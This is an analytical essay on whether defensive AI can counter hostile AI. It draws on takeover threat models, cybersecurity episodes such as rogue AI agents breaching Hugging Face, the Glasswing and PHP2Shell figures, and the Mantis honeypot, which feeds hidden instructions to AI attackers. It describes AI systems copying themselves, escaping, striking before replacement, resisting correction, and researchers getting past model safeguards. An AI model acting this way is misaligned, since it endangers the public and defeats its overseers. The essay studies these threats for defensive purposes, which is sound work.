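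Alexander therefore replaced the Dr. Evil example with a race between two developers. Dr. Good tests an AI until confident that it is safe. Dr. Amoral skips the testing, and so wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good, but publishing their research removes the advantage of having them. Suppose Dr. Good finishes a design that needs two years of testing, and Dr. Amoral is three years behind. If Dr. Good keeps the design secret, the tested AI has a year's head start. If Dr. Good publishes it, Dr. Amoral can switch on an untested copy two years before the tests end.

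The argument assumes that AI is hard to control and that it improves very suddenly, which Alexander calls a *hard takeoff*. In his example, an AI as clever as a cow in January is far beyond human ability by February. He points out that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. He agrees that OpenAI's plan would make the most sense if progress were slow and control easy. Ilya Sutskever's email to Musk a few weeks later rested on the same two assumptions. *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) defends openness partly on the basis of how much computing the first human-level AI would need.

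So far, AI progress has looked more gradual than sudden. An open-weight model took over AISI's simulated company only about three months after the first frontier model did, so nobody was years ahead. The break-in at Hugging Face is less reassuring about whether humans can keep control of AI. A sudden jump also remains possible, especially if AI systems come to do most of the work of improving AI.

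The best reply to the alignment condition is that a defender may not need a system as powerful, or as free to act on its own, as the attacker's. The deliberately limited systems Holden Karnofsky describes might be good enough to find flaws and give an engineer the patches.

### Acting in time

Barten and Martin describe two kinds of takeover. In one, an AI becomes part of the economy, hides its aims and builds up resources before it strikes. Defenders have plenty of time, but nothing looks wrong. In the other, which they call a "blitz", a less capable AI attacks at once, perhaps because it expects its developer to replace it soon and prefers a small chance of success to none. Defenders can see this attack but may have only hours to respond.

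Ordinary hacking is already getting faster. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, said in an interview (*'Tech debt coming due'*, Khaleej Times, 2026) that it used to take a month or two for someone to demonstrate how to exploit a new flaw, and another month or two for the method to appear in criminals' ready-made tools. He said these delays were now hours or days. Attackers have historically exploited only 5% or 6% of flaws, and Daniel saw no sign of that share rising, but companies no longer have time to test every patch thoroughly.

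A defender deciding how careful to be should also count the risk of delay. Suppose a company's patch has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million breakdown, for an expected cost of $10,000. A week of testing would remove that risk but add a 0.1% chance of a $50 million attack, for an expected cost of $50,000. The company should install the patch now. A hospital might still reasonably wait, since a breakdown there could kill someone.

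Supporters of defensive AI reply that defenders can start earlier. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*, OpenAI at first released some of its hacking capabilities only to trusted defenders. This advantage is limited because such capabilities soon spread. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, urges organisations to use the time before AI-automated attacks become more capable.

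The way an organization handles warnings can waste much of this time. The agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists among the repairs a change to alert staff to serious warnings within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that some of the delay came from getting the warning to a person, which a more capable model would not have fixed.

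### When one route is enough

Barten and Martin argue that the whole defence fails if an attacker can beat it in even one domain where winning is enough for a takeover. They call this the *single domain theorem*.

Put like that, the theorem is almost true by definition. It is still a useful warning against averaging. Suppose there are five independent routes to a catastrophe, and defences reduce the chance of success to 1% on four of them but only to 20% on the fifth. The total risk is

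1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.8 ≈ 23%.

Making the four good defences perfect would reduce the overall risk only to 20%, whereas halving the risk on the weak route would reduce it to about 14%.

It is hard to decide what counts as a domain. Barten and Martin's list includes long-term planning, hacking and the manipulation of people, but these are abilities, and most attacks need several of them plus some physical equipment. An AI that persuades a technician to help it still needs the technician's laboratory to work. If an attack has five necessary steps and defenders have an independent 50% chance of stopping each one, it succeeds only about 3% of the time. Barten and Martin themselves recommend this kind of layered protection, which they call the "Swiss cheese" model because every layer has holes but few holes go through all the layers.

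So the theorem and the layers are compatible. Each route to catastrophe needs its own layers, and strong layers on one route do not help much on another. Barten and Martin give the example of an AI that escapes, persuades someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again. Keeping such weapons disconnected from networks would interrupt that sequence without any defensive AI.

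"Sufficient for a takeover" is also a demanding condition. Hackers who shut down a country's electricity for a week would do terrible damage, but its army, police and engineers would still be there to respond. Someone who wants to rule has to keep power after winning it, but killing everyone doesn't require that. The theorem is therefore most worrying when applied to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual and to weapons that could kill most people in one release. It doesn't help us judge whether anyone could obtain such a weapon.

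### Letting the AI act

A defensive AI might detect an attack and find a way to stop it, but have to wait for approval from a person who doesn't trust it. Byrnes expects responsible people to be reluctant to use AGI aggressively.

Organizations often have good reason not to let a defensive AI act on its own. Suppose an AI examines 10,000 suspicious events a day on a hospital's network, of which 10 are real attacks, and it correctly identifies 99% of the attacks and 99% of the harmless events. It will catch about 10 attacks and raise about 100 false alarms. If it shut down a machine after every alarm, more than nine in ten shutdowns would be mistakes, and the hospital would soon switch the AI off.

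One solution is to give the AI more freedom where its mistakes are easy to undo. It could disconnect an office laptop for ten minutes without asking, but would need an engineer's approval to touch a ventilator. This should work for most everyday attacks. It works less well if the attacker targets the ventilators first, or if the only effective response is drastic.

Byrnes's more extreme possibilities include a friendly AGI that is not *corrigible*, meaning it does not let people correct it or switch it off. Such a defender could keep working even if its operator panicked or was blackmailed by an attacker. But people would have given up control of the AGI for safety, and they could not regain that control if its aims were slightly wrong. Ben Goertzel's AI Nanny has the same weakness.

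### What the law allows a defender to do

Attackers can break the law by spreading through hacked servers, spending stolen money and tricking people into helping them. A defensive AI that follows its operators' intentions has to stay within the law because its operators must, and they are liable for what it does. Barten and Martin conclude that LeCun's good AI may not be *allowed* to stop the bad one. They distinguish five kinds of organisation that could run a defensive AI.

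| Form | What it may do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protect its clients' own systems | Few legal options on anyone else's |
| Police | Act against lawbreakers, with wider powers than a company | Only after someone breaks the law, and only on the state's territory |
| Army | Act abroad, under the law of war | Usually not against the state's own citizens, and an attack may start a war |
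| Security service | Operate secretly at home or abroad, possibly outside local law | Discovery may lead to escalation |
| Sovereign (an AI that has taken over the functions of a state or closely advises its leader) | Anything the constitution permits | May need a democratic mandate of its own |

If a hostile AI on a rented server abroad attacks a hospital, a security company can block the traffic and repair the hospital's computers, but the server will keep attacking other hospitals. The police can seize servers only in their own country, so they would have to ask the foreign police to seize this one. A security service might disable it secretly. The army could destroy it, but the other country may regard that as an act of war. A sovereign AI could choose among these options quickly, but its constitution would not give it any rights in another country.

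The police can do more than the table suggests, because planning or attempting a serious crime is usually itself a crime, and police forces in different countries often cooperate. The hardest case is an AI that gains power without breaking any law, perhaps through persuasion and good business. Barten and Martin think nobody could legally stop such an AI, even if its owner wanted it to take over.

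They also distinguish cases by whether the owner of the hostile AI wants it stopped. In July, OpenAI wanted its agents stopped, so nobody had to overrule it. Misuse is harder to stop because the owner is the attacker. This weakens their own example of LogiCore-7, an imaginary logistics AI that passes its safety tests but secretly starts copying itself and exploring connected networks. Monitoring software detects odd encrypted traffic and unusual use of computing power, and people isolate the servers in time. But LogiCore-7 runs on known servers whose owners are willing to disconnect them, which would not be true of a criminal's private copy.

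Governments could pass more permissive laws for defensive AI, but such laws might themselves become dangerous. The public might also react strongly against a powerful AI that broke the rules. In the extreme case, the defensive AI might be able to continue only by taking over the world itself.

Obeying the law also has advantages. Barten and Martin mention money, staff, public credibility, communication channels and cooperation with the authorities. A legitimate company can also buy computing power openly and study its own software and records, while a criminal has to hide and can't ask a program's maker for help. Hugging Face reported the July attack to law enforcement and hired outside investigators, and according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) it worked with OpenAI on the investigation.

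These advantages resemble the majority's lead in Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing argument, and they have a similar gap. Society as a whole has the money and the experts, but an individual hospital may have neither. In August 2026, OpenAI published an industry letter that called for funding for essential services that lack the staff or budget to act. It also called for hospitals, water utilities and local governments to get capable defensive AI and hands-on support, which suggests that they don't already have them.

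### When defenders could not use the best models

Hugging Face had money, experts and the right to investigate its own computers, and the AI models still refused to help.

Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring had detected the break-in. The company then wanted AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events and work out what the attackers had done, which passwords and keys they had touched, and which activity was a decoy. This meant giving a model large quantities of real attack commands. The company tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face didn't name the models. Axios mentioned Anthropic's Mythos, while *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Claude Opus and Fable.

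Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and ran it on its own computers so that the analysis sent no credentials or attack data outside the company. Hugging Face says AI did in hours what would usually take days. Fortune (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 also helped detect the attack, but Hugging Face mentions the model only in connection with the analysis.

Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told CNA, in *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers still have capable models creates "an asymmetric disadvantage". That fairly describes what happened, but the safeguards exist because attackers pretend to be defenders, as the Chinese spies did when they tricked Claude Code in 2025. A model that helps everyone who claims to be investigating a hack will also help hackers who make that claim.

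Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advised defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. OpenAI later gave the company approved access, which would have been more useful before the break-in. Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to improvise, whereas many small organisations don't have the computers to run GLM-5.2 themselves.

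A month earlier, an American government order had cut approved defenders off from a model as well. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a government letter on 12 June ordered it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those it employed, without giving details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

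The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that many less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong commercial reason to play down the problem. If the results are right, though, the suspension kept very little from attackers.

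The government's controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models kept more from defenders than from attackers. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, around 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. These defenders had been without it for two weeks, and foreign defenders went without it for longer. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it stops more harmless programming requests too.

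The suspension did not affect anyone using an open-weight model. A hospital that relies on one company's model for protection now has to plan for the company, or its government, withdrawing it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

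### Patching computers without waiting for their owners

In October 2026, after two months of work on flaws in the web language PHP, OpenAI proposed a procedure for repairing dangerous flaws in widely used software. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes five stages:

1. The people who maintain the software confirm the flaw with researchers and technical partners, then build and test a patch. They also use frontier models to look for ways around it.
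2. Some affected organisations hear early, so that they can prepare.
3. Governments join the response.
4. The maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help people install it.

The maintainers decide who hears about the flaw early. They consider how much an organisation protects others, how long it needs, and whether it can keep a secret. Secrecy matters because even a vague warning may help an attacker find the flaw.

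This procedure does not help if nobody installs the patch. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that 73% of online PHP installations were running versions that were no longer actively supported. OpenAI therefore asked whether governments or operators who own a system, or have authority to manage it, should be able to use a flaw to get in and patch it if they have lost administrative access. A hospital might want to do this if its only technician had left with the password.

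OpenAI also outlined a more ambitious future in which AI constantly scans the whole internet and either alerts the owners of vulnerable sites or patches the systems itself. Doing this without the owners' agreement would be a large change from ordinary practice. OpenAI's own disclosure policy is to report flaws privately and usually to publish them only with the maker's or maintainer's consent.

Repairing computers without their owners' permission has gone wrong before. In 2003 someone released Welchia, a computer worm that broke into Windows machines, removed a harmful worm called Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. It produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks. A carefully designed AI might avoid that mistake but could still break an old medical device by patching the faulty software it depends on. And anyone who hijacked a system that could enter every vulnerable computer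 on the internet could use it to attack them all.

Courts offer a more cautious way to authorise such work. In 2021 an American court let the FBI delete hackers' back doors from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers without first asking the owners. The FBI left the underlying flaws for the owners to patch. A similar order could permit one specific repair on one kind of machine, but it would apply only in the court's own country and might come too late if attackers need just a few hours.

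### Who commands the strongest defender

A defensive AI that could beat every attacker could probably beat everyone else too. Barten and Martin say that the first four of their institutional forms would have to be reliably aligned with the intentions of a country's political leaders. This would protect the public from the AI, but not from the leaders. Successful alignment could even remove one of the checks on a would-be dictator, because soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd and a perfectly obedient AI would not.

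Alexander was less worried about this than OpenAI's founders were. He thought a government would notice and act if a company became even a quarter as powerful as itself. He also pointed out that the United States mostly failed to press its advantage when it alone had nuclear weapons, and he thought bad rulers would be far better than extinction. His argument is more reassuring about companies than about governments, because nobody can rely on a government to break up its own monopoly. In *Clopen AI*, which reviews the debate that followed his essay, Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) thought people were justified in fearing such a concentration of power.

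Supporters of defensive AI mostly respond by proposing to divide the power or by choosing protection that gives nobody power over anyone else. Bengio would divide it among several laboratories, while Buterin's air filters are an example of the second approach. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It says the June directive did not follow such a process.

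Dividing power over the AI slows its response, because more people have to agree before it acts. A sensible compromise would require more approval for more intrusive actions. A hospital could disconnect its own machines immediately, the police would need a court order to enter somebody else's, and an attack on a server abroad would need the consent of ministers and perhaps a legislature. However, a defender's most powerful responses would then be its slowest. A government under attack would be tempted to suspend the approval requirements, and might not restore them afterwards.

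## Cyberattack and cyberdefence as the first large test

Computer security is the first field in which attackers and defenders have both used capable AI on a large scale. In 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders a strong hacking model before attackers could get a comparable one. That year, several teams also used AI to turn an old weakness in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, into a working attack so that the weakness could be fixed. If defensive AI can hold off malicious AI in any field, it should be able to in this one, because defenders had the better tools and got them first.

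### What happens when both sides get better

An improvement available to both attackers and defenders may not cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, illustrate this with a country building a wall along its border. An attacker can walk round a wall that covers half the border, so a wall that covers all of it gives far more than twice the protection. Doubling both sides' budgets could therefore change who wins.

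Their model of hacking is about flaws that the defenders don't yet know of. "Defenders" here means everyone who would want a flaw patched, and the attacker gains a usable flaw by finding one that none of them has found. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them, the defenders find *D*, and the two searches are independent. The attacker can then expect to keep

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*.

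The model is simpler still if the two sides are equally good at searching. Each finds a share *x* of the flaws, the defenders miss a share 1 − *x* of whatever the attacker finds, and the attacker keeps

*Nx*(1 − *x*).

When attackers and defenders both get better tools for finding software flaws, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds the same share of them, and attackers can use only the flaws that defenders miss. If each side finds 10%, they rarely find the same ones, and attackers have 9 usable flaws on average. That number rises to 25 when each side finds half, then falls back to 9 when each finds 90%, because defenders have found nearly all of the flaws.

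Garfinkel and Dafoe don't expect this pattern in every kind of conflict. They think that in missile attacks on ships, growth on both sides probably favours the attacker throughout, because interceptors sometimes miss and a ship cannot fill the whole sky with them. Software is more promising for defenders because a program has a limited number of flaws and a patch removes a flaw completely.

But their model treats a flaw as closed once the defenders have found it. In practice somebody has to write a patch and other people have to install it. Suppose this happens for only a share *f* of the flaws that defenders find. The attacker then keeps *Nx*(1 − *fx*), which for 100 flaws gives these numbers:

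| Share of flaws each side finds | Defenders fix all they find | Defenders fix half | Defenders fix a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 | 47.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 | 82 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 | 90 |

If defenders fix no more than half of the flaws they find, improving a flaw-finding tool that everyone has increases the number of flaws attackers can exploit, however good the tool becomes.

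A head start in finding flaws also helps defenders little if they don't fix what they find. Suppose a piece of software has 100 flaws, and defenders have found 90 of them while attackers, searching independently, have found 50. Attackers can still use about 5 flaws if defenders fix all 90, but about 45 if defenders fix only a tenth of the 90.

The formula also leaves out some important factors. Two AI models may tend to find the same flaws, especially if they are copies of one another. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap helps defenders, but it helps much less if the flaws they find stay unfixed. Programmers also keep adding new flaws, so defenders have to find them faster than they appear. And the formula counts flaws, although an attacker may need only one. Fixing 90 other flaws does little to protect a hospital whose website contains one of the attacker's nine.

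In 2018 the security expert Bruce Schneier was cautiously optimistic that AI could end the long-standing advantage of attack over defence on the internet, largely because slow human work was holding defence back more. In 2026 AI removed much of that work from finding flaws, but repairing them changed much less.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish AISI's simulated attack on a company. These partners maintain software that many others depend on. By 22 May they had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious.

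Mozilla's experience is the best example in the project's favour. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an older Claude model had already found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single release.

Anthropic also ran the model itself on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them (14%). Anthropic pointed out that maintainers had not had long to respond and that some patches are released without an announcement. It also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to slow down.

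Companies repairing their own code worked much faster and fixed far more flaws, even with a less capable model. Customers of Claude Security, a product that used this model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that a company can change its own code, while an outsider has to persuade a volunteer to make the change.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and said Anthropic would gradually shift its help from finding flaws to fixing them. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to open-source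 security and began giving customers the results of Mythos 5 scans, but not the model itself.

Anthropic publishes running totals for the open-source part of the project. The table combines Anthropic's (2026) figures for 2 November with the security company VulnCheck's count of Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual findings.

| Stage | Findings | Share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|
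| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Reported to maintainers, some without review | 5,087 | 13.4% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 9.6% |
| Patched, according to Anthropic | 629 | 1.7% |
| Marked as fixed in the public ledger | 217 | 0.6% |

The public ledger has 7,349 entries, so fewer than a fifth of the candidates appear in it. Maintainers have patched 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%. This is probably the most useful percentage, and it is close to the worst column of the model above. It may understate how many flaws maintainers will eventually patch, because many of the reports were recent. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded only 1,596 reports in May.

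### How bad the numbers are

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, thinks Glasswing's results are very bad. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he calculates that Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings between September and November, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes. He suspects that the project's launch claims were partly marketing, though he accepts that AI is good at finding flaws.

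The figure of 217 fixes is almost certainly too low, even for the open-source work. The ledger shows the details of a finding only after a waiting period, and Garrity counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws that he could attribute to Anthropic. In September he had also noticed that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches when the ledger showed 202. The dashboard's figure then rose by 208 in about two months, so repairs continued, but they fell much further behind discovery.

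More importantly, the ledger omits what partners fixed in their own software. Mozilla alone made 271 repairs, more than the 217 that news reports presented as the result of the whole project. However, nobody outside Anthropic can check the partners' total, and the company had a commercial reason to report a high one.

Garrity also points out that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws. This doesn't tell us much, because we would expect a low number both if defenders had found and patched the flaws first and if the flaws had never been worth using.

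Garrity (2026) has stronger evidence on severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* compares findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. An overworked maintainer who wants to fix the worst flaws first can't rely on Claude's ratings.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had gone through 34 of them by 6 November. According to VulnCheck, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine were still awaiting a decision. About three-quarters of the 25 reports he had ruled on were wrong.

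That seems hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) partly explains the difference. The figure covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and it counts duplicates and real bugs that maintainers decide not to fix. The curl reports came through a newer scanning service that leaves the checking to maintainers. Programmers have also examined curl closely for decades, so it may have fewer serious flaws left than most projects.

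Anthropic introduced the service because it could not check everything itself. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the company said in October it had more than 29,000 candidates and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk.

This moves the backlog from Anthropic to the maintainers. If checking a report takes two hours and one report in four is real, a maintainer spends eight hours checking reports for each real flaw, before anyone starts on the patch. At the patching rate of the two months before November, maintainers would need more than three years to get through the roughly 4,500 reported findings still open, though some will turn out not to be flaws.

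### Whether AI can do the repairs

The obvious solution is to have AI write the patches too. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The finalists built systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and together the systems found 54 of these and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. The average task cost about $152.

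Fixing 80% of the planted flaws they found would leave defenders much better off than fixing 12%, and AI models have improved a great deal since. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches. But a patch that passes a competition's tests may still break somebody's program, and a maintainer has to take responsibility for it. Fear of breaking programs can delay a repair for years even when maintainers know about the problem, as happened with PHP.

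### PHP2Shell

When PHP runs out of memory, it immediately abandons its current task, which can leave half-built data that the clean-up code then treats as complete. An attacker can exploit this to run commands on the server by sending a web request with the right content. Researchers named the attack PHP2Shell, and it involves two related flaws. Tom's Hardware traces the weakness to an old design decision in PHP's error handling.

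A developer working for the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, noticed signs of the memory problem in 2024. According to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), nobody knew of a way to attack it at the time, and other problems looked more urgent. The proposed repairs could also have broken existing programs, so the developers debated them without choosing one. The foundation later called this a structural failure. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026) reports that the foundation had one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors.

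AI made the old bug exploitable. The security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026 under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, and on 11 August its researchers reported a way to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. Another security firm, Wiz, reported a further route on 24 August, and OpenAI reported one more on 18 September. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* quotes a Wiz researcher as saying that the bug had survived because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". People still chose where to look, and a Calif researcher warned that no model finds every bug with simple prompts.

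Three teams finding related problems within two weeks suggests that the overlap in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model occurs in practice. The overlap helped PHP because the reports confirmed one another, but it also meant that an attacker with similar tools might find the same problems while the defenders were still preparing.

The preparation took ten weeks. Besides writing the patch, the PHP team worked with companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare, which built ways to detect and block the attack, according to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026). They planned to publish everything on 22 October. The last few days went badly:

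- **17 October.** One of Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to use the flaws. Amazon could not explain how the attacker knew about them.
- **20 October, about 15:00 UTC.** The flaws' catalogue numbers began to spread online. A self-employed consultant who had posted them later apologised, saying that a contact had told them there was no secrecy agreement, as Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports. PHP brought the release forward by a day.
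- **About 20:00.** Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working. It deleted the video, but copies spread.
- **21 October, about 02:00.** Amazon's decoys began to record several versions of the attack.
- **07:41.** Chainguard, a security company that had received the patch in confidence, released repaired software more than six hours early. Attackers could now compare it with the old version to work out the flaw. Chainguard's chief executive defended the decision.
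- **14:00.** PHP released the patches.

The times for 20 and 21 October, apart from Amazon's, come from the PHP Foundation's account, which Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) summarises. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the release, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours and then millions.

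Most of these mistakes had little to do with AI. A careful plan depended on dozens of people at competing companies keeping a secret, and several of them did not. Better models could reduce how long a secret has to last, but they also reduce the time attackers need to use it once it gets out. Google's report on a system that compares software before and after a patch shows that attackers have started to automate this step.

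### Who was still exposed

The PHP team released patches for all supported versions and minimal fixes for three versions it no longer supported, but nothing for older ones. According to Tom's Hardware, about 7.7% of PHP websites still use version 5, for which all support ended in 2018.

Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 34.4 million vulnerable installations on 23 October, according to Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*. Four days later, 32.5 million were still vulnerable, and 11.2 million had a repaired version, about 26% of the installations whose version Censys could see. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) adds that patching surged for two days and then dropped sharply.

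These counts are rough. More than 60 million other installations had no visible version number, and some Linux distributions patch old versions of PHP without changing the version number, so some servers that looked vulnerable were safe. One server can also run several PHP services, which may be why other scanners counted only a few million machines.

The repair share in the model is therefore the share of discovered flaws that maintainers patch, multiplied by the share of servers that install each patch. If those shares are 90% and 26%, defenders have closed only 23% of the openings. Glasswing mostly shows how hard it is to raise the first share, and PHP2Shell shows how hard it is to raise the second. A better flaw-finding model doesn't protect websites that their owners have forgotten, because nobody installs the patches.

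Filters can protect some of those websites anyway. Cloudflare switched on its protection about nine hours before the patches came out, including for non-paying customers. Filtering doesn't require entering the owners' computers, so it avoids most of the legal trouble with patching other people's machines. But filters cover only sites whose traffic passes through them, and attackers soon altered their requests to get around them, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide*.

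### Whether the attacks worked

News reports gave very different impressions of the damage, partly because "exploited" can mean that someone tried the attack, that it worked on a decoy, or that it worked on a real victim.

Attackers certainly tried to exploit the two flaws. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reports that the attack also worked on servers that Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had set up as bait. He recorded attackers running commands on them, though the conditions there favoured the attackers. On 26 October the US cybersecurity agency CISA added both flaws to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, but it did not name a victim.

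Security companies withdrew the early reports of real victims. Sophos reported a successful attack on a customer and withdrew the claim on 22 October, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks said attackers had used PHP2Shell to enter a European government's systems, then retracted the claim because they could not confirm how the attackers had got in.

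By mid-November there were a handful of confirmed break-ins. The consultant Daniel Card told ITPro that most involved Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet, and that he had seen no sign of mass exploitation (*The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*). More cases may emerge, since victims often take weeks or months to discover and confirm a break-in.

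Millions of attempts led to very few known successes. The ten weeks of preparation probably explain only part of this, which makes it weaker evidence for defensive AI. The filters probably stopped many attacks, but the attack was also difficult, because taking control of a server usually required knowing its exact version and build of PHP. That difficulty may not last, since VulnCheck produced a version of the attack that got past a common memory protection on several releases.

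An easier flaw three months earlier had a worse result. Researchers at Searchlight Cyber used the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a way to take over websites running recent versions of WordPress, the popular publishing software. The details came out on 17 July, and attackers were using the flaw within two days of the patch. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* (2026) reports that attackers left programs on real servers that let them return later. Defenders had found this flaw first too, but they could not get every site patched in time.

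It is also unclear how much the attackers in either case relied on AI. Both cases are good tests of what happens when defenders use AI to find flaws, but weaker tests of a contest between AI systems.

### Decoys

Amazon knew about the attempt on 17 October only because an attacker had interacted with one of its decoys. A decoy server, or *honeypot*, has no legitimate users, so almost any activity on it is suspicious. Decoys therefore largely avoid the false alarms that make a hospital reluctant to let a defensive AI shut down machines.

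Decoys may be especially useful against AI attackers. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Dario Pasquini, Evgenios Kornaropoulos and Giuseppe Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that lures attackers with deliberately weak services. The replies from those services contain hidden instructions that a person would ignore but a language model may follow. Following them can tie the model up in useless work or even give the defender access to the attacker's computer. In the paper's experiments, Mantis worked against automated attackers more than 95% of the time.

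The models tested are now old, and developers have since worked hard to stop models from obeying instructions hidden in what they read. That work also protects malicious actors who use the newer models. Gaining access to the attacker's computer may also be illegal, particularly if it belongs to another victim. Wasting the attacker's time is safer, and it would slow an attack even if the attacker eventually noticed.

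Decoys work best against attackers that try everything, so the fast but noisy tools Google described should often run into them. A patient spy who already knows which machine to attack could avoid them.

### Whether the balance rarely changes

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that worry about the balance is misplaced because earlier technologies greatly strengthened both attack and defence without giving either a lasting advantage. In computer security, one of his examples, attackers and defenders are both far more capable than they were decades ago, yet computers are still worth using. He expects AI to be similar.

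Garfinkel and Dafoe's model shows how this could happen. Suppose there are 100 flaws and defenders repair every one they find. The attacker is left with 21 usable flaws when each side finds 30% of them, and still 21 when each side finds 70%. If defenders repair only a tenth of what they find, the same increase in discovery raises the attacker's total from 29 to 65. The balance can therefore stay steady for a long time while repair keeps up with discovery, then shift quickly when repair falls behind.

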